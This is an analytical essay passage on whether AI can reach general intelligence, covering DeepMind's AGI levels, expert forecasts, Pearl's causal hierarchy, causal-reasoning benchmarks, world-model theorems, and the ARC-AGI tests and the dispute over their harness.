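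He also argues that a test score does not show how a model got its answers, since it may have memorised them. This is a serious problem for published tests but not an objection to DeepMind's levels, which do not depend on how a model gets its answers.

### DeepMind on progress beyond human level

DeepMind's researchers have mostly asked what happens after AGI. In their 2025 paper on AGI safety, Shah and colleagues assumed that developers would keep using the current paradigm and that AI might advance beyond human level, since they saw no fundamental obstacle to it. They made these assumptions to plan safety work, which has to cover even uncertain dangers.

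Genewein and colleagues examine the same stretch of progress in more detail. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale. Their standard for superintelligence is much higher than the one used here. A system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot build a superintelligence themselves. A system at expert level on a broad set of tasks would fall between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

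Both levels are points on a continuum, for which the report borrows a theoretical measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ)

where the sum covers every computable task μ, V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple tasks therefore count for more. The agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, is impossible to compute, so real machines can only approximate it. The formula shows that there is theoretical room above human intelligence, but not that any known method can use it.

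The report describes four paths from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. Developers might scale up AGI or discover a new paradigm. Superintelligence might also emerge from large groups of AI agents working together, or from AI systems that improve AI. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that scaling will not be enough by including a new paradigm among the paths. They write that progress under the current paradigm may reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade.

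The last path could be the fastest. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x. If better AI also speeds up the research that improves it, the rate could instead be proportional to x². The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting value, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, x becomes infinite at time 1/(kx₀), which is where the mathematical idea of a singularity comes from. Nothing physical grows without limit, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow the growth into an S-shaped curve, but they do not know when.

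*Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a short summary of the report, lists six such obstacles, including a shortage of data and the slow pace of experiments in the physical world. The one closest to a missing breakthrough is the "Abstraction Barrier", the difficulty of forming new concepts from raw data. The report links this to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and communicate information slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they must compress the world into abstractions. Machines exchange information so quickly that they may never need to form such abstractions.

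Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to learn human abstractions from human data, though they are not sure this is enough. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis fits both views, since it contained no new concepts and none turned out to be necessary.

Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. Developers can copy them exactly, speed them up, give them larger memories and let them share what they learn. This is a good argument about what would follow AGI, but it does not show that current methods will produce the first AGI, since the report deliberately sets aside when that will happen. Copying a system also copies its weaknesses, so a million copies of a system that cannot frame a new problem might all get stuck on the same problem.

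### What forecasts reveal about breakthroughs

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 when AGI will arrive. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median estimate of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

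AI Impacts put a similar question to 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They gave an even chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 738 researchers surveyed a year earlier had given 2060. But when the 2023 respondents were asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, this 69-year gap shows how much such forecasts depend on the wording.

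These forecasts are compatible with AAAI's result. A researcher can think scaling is unlikely to produce AGI and still expect AGI by 2050, because 24 years is long enough for somebody to find a new idea, and the transformer itself is less than ten years old. Another researcher might give the same date because they expect scaling to take that long, so the median date can't be used to tell whether researchers think scaling will be enough.

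Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are better evidence of confidence in current methods than longer forecasts are, since they leave little time to discover and develop a new principle. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", as Digital Journal reported, he was in effect expressing that confidence. Experts have tended to be too cautious about recent progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating it. This is a reason to give less weight to distant dates, but benchmarks cover measurable tasks, and the critics' doubts are mostly about abilities that are harder to test.

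Researchers could learn more by asking experts how likely AGI is by a given year if nobody discovers a new principle of learning. They would need to define "AGI" and "new principle" in advance. The difference between the experts' answer and their forecast without that condition would show how much they are counting on a breakthrough.

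## Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning

AI Impacts listed causal reasoning among AI's missing abilities in 2019, and AAAI's panel saw it as a gap in 2025. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has made the most precise argument that machine learning cannot supply it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that the learning systems of the day worked almost entirely with statistical patterns and so could not be the basis of human-level AI. His argument relies on a three-level scale that ranks questions by the information needed to answer them.

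| Level | Activity | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Association | Seeing | What does X tell me about Y? | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| 2: Intervention | Doing | What happens to Y if I do X? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| 3: Counterfactuals | Imagining | What would Y have been if X had been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

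A shop's sales records can show an association, such as that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The records alone cannot show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because past price rises may have had causes, such as a shortage, that also changed what people bought.

Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes, and that more data of the same kind would not help. He wanted to equip machines with structural causal models, which specify what influences what and by which equations. The mathematics already existed, but building it into learning machines would have been a new design principle.

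### Two worked examples

Suppose X records whether a patient took a drug and Y whether she recovered, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In model A, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X 80 per cent of the time. In model B, a hidden coin sets X, and Y copies the hidden coin 80 per cent of the time. The hidden coin could represent whether the illness is mild, if doctors give the drug only to mild cases and those patients usually recover anyway.

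Both models produce the same records: 40 per cent of patients take the drug and recover, 40 per cent do neither, 10 per cent take it without recovering, and 10 per cent recover without it. If somebody gives the drug to everyone, which Pearl writes as do(X = 1), the probability of recovery (Y = 1) in model A is 0.8. In model B, the hidden coin is still 1 only half the time, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The drug works in model A and does nothing in model B, but nobody could determine which model is correct from patient records alone, however many they had.

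Records can even make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug helps only people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have, so the patients who get it are mostly those it helps.

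Experiments have a similar limit. Let U be a fair coin that nobody can see. In one model, Y = U, so the drug has no effect on anyone. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ. In this second model, the half of patients with U = 0 recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. A trial gives the same result in both models, because half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover.

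A patient who took the drug and recovered has X = 1 and Y = 1. In the first model, U must be 1, so she would have recovered without the drug, while in the second, U must be 0, so she would not have. The models make the same predictions about every possible experiment but imply opposite answers about this patient. Courts face this type of question when they decide whether a product caused someone's injury.

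### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal system, complete knowledge at one level does not settle every question at the levels above. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. One exception is a system where X is a coin toss and Y always equals X, in which experiments also settle the counterfactuals. But the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. Without assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all interventions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also notes.

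The theorem therefore implies that no method can reliably predict the effects of every action from observations alone if it assumes nothing about the system. Unlimited computing power would not help, because models A and B produce identical observations but the correct answers differ between them.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that this does not make causal inference impossible, because researchers can add assumptions. Suppose that half of all patients have a mild illness, and that 80 per cent of the mild cases and 20 per cent of the severe ones take a drug. Mild cases recover 90 per cent of the time and severe cases 30 per cent, with or without it. The records will show recovery rates of 78 per cent with the drug and 42 per cent without. If severity, Z, is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery, researchers can correct for it with the formula

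P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum covers each value z of Z. It gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 per cent in both cases, so the apparent benefit disappears. The observations cannot prove that severity is the only common influence. That has to come from knowledge of medicine.

### Whether the theorem binds language models

The theorem applies to a language model that has only a spreadsheet of patient records, just as it applies to a human statistician. But language models learn mostly from text, and some of that text reports experiments. By learning to predict a sentence such as "In a randomised trial, the drug made no difference", a language model can learn the result of an intervention. It can then tell model A from model B without treating anybody. This reply to Pearl assumes that someone has run the experiment and reported it accurately, and that training gives the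 report more weight than the texts that confuse correlation with causation.

Matej Zečević and colleagues drew a sceptical conclusion from the same observation in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They suggested that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has picked up correlations between causal statements in its training text, so it can repeat that altitude affects temperature without being able to work out causal effects itself. They tested the models of the time and found them weak even at repeating causal facts. Their objection matters for Pearl's challenge, which was about interventions nobody had described to the machine, but less for everyday questions. People also learn most of their causal knowledge, such as the dangers of smoking, from what others tell them.

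A system can also gather evidence by acting. Pearl observed that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by carrying out their actions. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly list reinforcement learning at the second level. A programming agent that changes one line of code and reruns the tests is doing a small experiment. The agent must control the variable and be able to try different values, which is possible with a line of code but not with a national ban on cigarettes.

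Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that passive training can prepare a system to experiment. They trained an agent only to imitate the records of an expert that first ran experiments and then used the results to pursue a goal. The trained agent could experiment on new systems and exploit causal links that had never appeared in its training data. Language models could also apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. This approach requires training records that include experiments and a system that is free to act after training. If a model cannot act, it could still propose a good experiment, but someone else would have to run it.

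### Written tests

The first large tests supported the sceptics. Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from the correlations between variables in a closed system, meaning one with no hidden causes. Some of the questions would be unanswerable without that assumption. Seventeen language models did little better than chance. Further training on such questions raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

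Jin and colleagues also built CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question describes a causal diagram in words, gives some probabilities and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), early results showed that even the best models made systematic errors about interventions and counterfactuals.

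Scores on CLadder have since risen almost to the maximum, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that high scores mean little. They generated 9,866 new questions and compared language models with a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. The random forest received only superficial features of each question, such as its length, some of its probabilities and whether it contained the word "increase". They also used CounterBench, a benchmark of similar questions about counterfactuals. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test.

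| System | CLadder (%) | CounterBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 50.3 |
| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8 | 79.1 |

The random forest did well because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. A model can answer many questions about the effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question is about X affecting Y or X not affecting Y.

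Clarke and colleagues then deleted the causal diagram and the background conditions. In theory, the questions have no definite answer without them, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models had learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

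This evidence counts more against the test than against the models. The random forest scored 87 per cent without the diagram, so the diagram rarely changes the answer, and a competent reasoner without it could also guess well by assuming no hidden causes. No one outside the companies can check what was in the training data. Exposure to CLadder also does not fully explain the results for GPT-5.5, which gained 13 points when it reasoned before answering, although reasoning might only have helped it apply the shortcuts.

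The CounterBench scores are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.5 did equally badly, even though they differ greatly on nearly every other test. If the scores are right, years of progress have not improved the models' ability to answer this kind of counterfactual question. However, the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may partly explain the result.

### Tests in which the model runs the experiments

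CLadder supplies the information needed for each inference, so even a flawless version would test only whether a model can use evidence. A scientist must also decide what evidence to collect. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates these two abilities.

In its repair test, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. An agent has 15 experiments to find out why. In each experiment it can measure 400 units as they are, or set any of about 25 controls and measure 400 new units. It can also write programs to analyse the data. A hidden causal model determines the results, and the benchmark assigns each control's role at random, so knowing about greenhouses is little help. The agent passes if it explains the causes correctly and its proposed repair achieves at least 90 per cent of the improvement from the best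 repair known to the evaluators.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4 per cent. These figures are rough because the main evaluation had only 54 cases, and Sol's pass rate ranged from 22 to 43 per cent over three runs.

The most informative cases for Pearl's argument are those in which a control that needs raising appears, from the passive data, to need lowering. An agent that relied on correlations would make things worse. Opus found a working repair in 38 per cent of 60 such cases, and Astra in 56 per cent of a much smaller sample. So these agents can get from seeing to doing, at least sometimes. Chen and colleagues gave them a way to experiment and run code, but no causal inference engine of the kind Pearl proposed.

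The GPT-6 models mostly failed later in the investigation. They tested the right controls in the right direction in almost 90 per cent of cases, but tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes. Limited memory was part of the difficulty, since each agent normally had access to only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent.

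These results are hard to judge because Chen and colleagues compared the agents with scripted procedures, not with human engineers. A script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them found a working repair in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for Astra. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data, but its success shows that an agent can often make a repair by methodical trial and error, without much understanding of the system.

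The models did far better when the question told them which cause and effect to examine. Nine of the 17 models that Chen and colleagues tested on such questions got at least 96 per cent right with one or more of the agent designs. This fits Roitblat's view that AI does best once people have turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one. It also suggests that the models' remaining weakness lies more in planning an investigation than in representing cause and effect.

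### Whether a general agent must contain a model of its world

Pearl argued that a machine needs a model of reality to reach human-level intelligence. Two theorems support this claim, but not his further claim that designers must build the model in.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision does not affect the circumstances on which its success depends. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no influence on the rain.

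The second theorem drops the requirement about changing environments and applies to goals with several steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of how likely an action in a given state is to lead to each possible next state. The paper proves that anyone who observes how a sufficiently capable agent acts on different goals can work out such a model from its choices.

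The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, pressing a button might open a door 70 per cent of the time. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent must commit to the door opening either more than k times or at most k times. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches shows the probability implicit in its behaviour, even if its designers never gave it a model.

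If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Suppose an agent can pursue goals with 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.02, so the agent could be badly wrong about rare events and still meet the standard. An agent that pursues only immediate results escapes the theorem altogether, because its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

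The proof also applies only if the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent can observe it completely, and every state can be reached from every other. Medicine violates the last condition because no treatment can return a dead patient to an earlier state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

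The theorem holds however developers train the agent, so a world model can arise without anyone designing one. But it does not show that today's language models have one, because nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's standard of competence, which applies to every goal up to the given length. The theorem also implies that anyone who believes language models cannot learn how actions change the world must expect them to fail at varied goals with many steps. Consistent success at such goals would be evidence against that belief.

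"World model" often means something different from what it means in Richens and colleagues' theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, and Yann LeCun has proposed training world models directly. The models in the theorem contain only the probabilities of the results of actions, which puts them at Pearl's second level. An agent could know all of these probabilities exactly and still be unable to say whether the patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

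## The ARC tests of solving unfamiliar problems

An agent that meets a new system, such as a greenhouse or a video game, has to work out its rules from limited experience. François Chollet considers this ability the core of intelligence, and he designed a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the puzzles. Language models now solve more than 90 per cent of them and have also done very well on two harder versions of the test, but whether this took a new idea is in dispute.

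### Skill and intelligence

Chollet argues that playing chess well is evidence that a person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game and people must use some general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for the chess computer Deep Blue, because its engineers used their own intelligence to program it to play.

Developers can also get skill without intelligence by using more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game, but it would fail at a different one. He gives OpenAI Five as a real example. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways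 to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet argues that a high score at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce the skill by supplying built-in knowledge or data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, expresses doubt that learning efficiently is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of it. Chollet presents his definition as useful and does not claim it is the only valid one.

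### Degrees of generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A network that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
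| Broad | A wide category of tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many domains | People |

In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning at the local degree of generalization and thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad degree, which ARC tests for. He added that a problem should be new to the developer as well as to the system. A programmer who has seen a type of puzzle can solve it herself and write the solution into the program, whose success then reflects only her intelligence. Chollet therefore kept some of the puzzles secret.

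### The terms of the measure

Chollet's formula scores a system over a scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration. He chose the tasks that matter to people, and rejected the attempt by Legg and Hutter to measure all intelligence on one universal scale. For a single task and a single course of training, the score is proportional to

skill × GD / (P + E)

where GD is the difficulty of generalization, P is the system's prior knowledge and E is its experience. The full measure weights each task by its importance and averages over the scope.

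All three quantities are fractions of the information in a solution, which Chollet measures by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. If that program is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already had the untrained system would need only 900 more bits to write it, P is 0.1. E is the share of relevant information that the system receives during training, excluding anything it has already absorbed. A system that needs to see the same fact several times before learning it therefore accumulates more experience.

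GD is the share of the solution still missing when one has the untrained system and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the test then includes −0.1 and the right label is true, this rule fails. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one would succeed. GD is high when the simplest rule that worked in training needs a lot of changes to work on the test.

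For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with a P of 0.1. One needs an E of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5. Their ratios are 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every task. ARC is a practical substitute. It limits experience to a few examples per puzzle and is designed to require only the prior knowledge people are born with.

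### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, about three on average, and then one more input grid. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then build the missing output, including its size. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. Chollet allowed three attempts and gave credit only for an exact answer.

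Here is a small puzzle based on one of his. R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

```
Example 1    R . . . B .    becomes    . . . R B .
Example 2    . B . . . R    becomes    . B R . . .
```

Test         . R .          becomes    ?
             . . .
             . . .
             . B .
```

The red square moves towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer has the red square directly above the blue one. A solver who decided after the first example that red moves right would get the second example wrong. One who decided that red slides along its row could not answer the test. Most of the real puzzles are harder. In one, a diagonal line has to bounce off obstacles, and in another the solver must find the shape that appears most often.

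The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols. They require only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge: understanding that objects hold together and act on each other by contact, that some things pursue goals, and how basic counting and geometry work. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private. He had little evidence about human performance and could report only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle.

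### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the first public contest drew 913 teams in 2020. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

Over the next four years developers made language models vastly larger, but their scores hardly improved. In December 2024 Chollet put GPT-3's 2020 score at 0 per cent and GPT-4o's 2024 score at 5 per cent. Small specialised systems did much better. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights using each puzzle's examples before answering it.

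The decisive result came that December, when o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet had started with Mike Knoop to run the contests, first estimated the cost of the cheaper run at about $20 a puzzle, and later raised its estimate to about $200. The foundation had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

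ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps. A puzzle may combine several rules, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all of them were solvable, and these people took about five minutes on each puzzle. In May 2025 the best models solved about 3 per cent. NVIDIA's team won that year's contest with 24 per cent, using a small network it had trained on artificial puzzles.

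By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called its cost per puzzle negligible. It had taken five years for a language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but little more than one for ARC-AGI-2, because developers already had reasoning models when the second test appeared and only had to improve them.

### Games without instructions

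ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation described this as the first major format change since 2019 and said the new test would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy so players can learn the controls, and later levels combine what they learned earlier. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help.

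ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that somebody finished each one, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

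The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by a middling player among the people who completed that level. The equation in ARC Prize's paper has the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 132 per cent. But the text gives a maximum of 115 per cent, and the official scorer applies the cap after squaring, according to *VISTA* (2026).

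Suppose the human figure for the fourth level of a six-level game is 20 actions. An agent that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 0.25. At 100 actions, five times the human figure, it would score 0.04, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point. An agent that finished in 10 actions would score 1.15.

Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. The weights in this game add up to 21, so the agent that took 40 actions on level four earns 0.25 × 4/21, or about 5 per cent of the game's maximum score, for that level. A player who completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/21, or about 48 per cent.

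The score counts only the actions an agent takes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing credit. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation it uses. An agent that tries thousands of moves in its reasoning gets the same credit as a person who sees the answer immediately, if both take the same number of actions.

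The leading models scored very poorly at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, under an early version of the rule that compared agents with the second-best human player. After ARC Prize revised its paper in April, the best score was 0.5 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Date | Score under the standard conditions (%) |
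|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |

### The dispute over the harness

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games in September. The difference in scores came from the harness, and people had been arguing about harnesses since the test began.

ARC Prize at first refused to count scores achieved with a harness, because a developer could write a strategy for the games into it. ARC Prize had good evidence for this concern from Duke University, where researchers built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

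ARC Prize also took the 97.1 per cent as evidence that models have no trouble perceiving the games, which they receive as text rather than pictures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. The Duke result doesn't settle the disagreement, because the harness let the model write programs to extract information from earlier frames, which may have helped it perceive them.

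In July OpenAI objected to the official conditions on different grounds. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work the game out again each turn. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

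The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's result for Sol with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus was tested on hidden games, which are harder than the public ones OpenAI used. The comparison therefore does not show that Sol was better. But if OpenAI's estimate for people is right, Sol with a working memory was not far behind the average tester. The official score of 7.8 per cent had made that gap look much wider.

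Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He told critics that a harness must not be custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes two scores for each model. Its Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six settings for how much it reasons before replying.

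| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its notes. In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness preserves.

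The Standard score measures how well a model plays when the only earlier reasoning it keeps is what it wrote down. It is the right figure for comparing companies, and on this measure the improvement was from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which were not measured on equal terms. The Provider Adapter score measures the performance a customer could get from the model with its usual memory features. It is the better figure for judging whether current methods can solve unfamiliar games, because these features are part of those methods and OpenAI did not build them for this test.

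With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

Astra still costs much more than people. Its best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and its best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

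The result is also relevant to Pearl's doubts about causal reasoning, because Astra can evidently learn how its actions change an unfamiliar world, at least when that world is small and its rules stay the same.

### Whether it took a new idea

Chollet's prediction was about training larger networks on more data. He expected this method to keep improving performance on familiar tasks without teaching the networks to handle new ones. Results on ARC-AGI-1 up to 2024 support his prediction, and in spring 2026 ARC Prize reported that the latest language models still did poorly on the test if they could not reason before answering.

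Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize call reasoning at the time of use "the key innovation". In December 2024 he described o3 as a genuine breakthrough and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the same result. So he counts reasoning at the time of use as a new idea, and on his account the sceptics of pure scaling were right.

The idea of having language models write out their steps was modest. ARC Prize traces it to 2022, when researchers found that prompting models to do this improved their answers. OpenAI then trained models to do it well, and ARC Prize describes the change as the start of a second kind of scaling.

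It also differed from what Chollet had proposed. In 2019 he recommended that developers build core knowledge into their systems by hand. A solver could then search for a program that fits each puzzle, written in a special programming language based on that knowledge. He thought that designing this language was critical to progress towards general AI. Researchers still work on this kind of search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. However, language models without any hand-built core knowledge solve over 90 per cent of that test.

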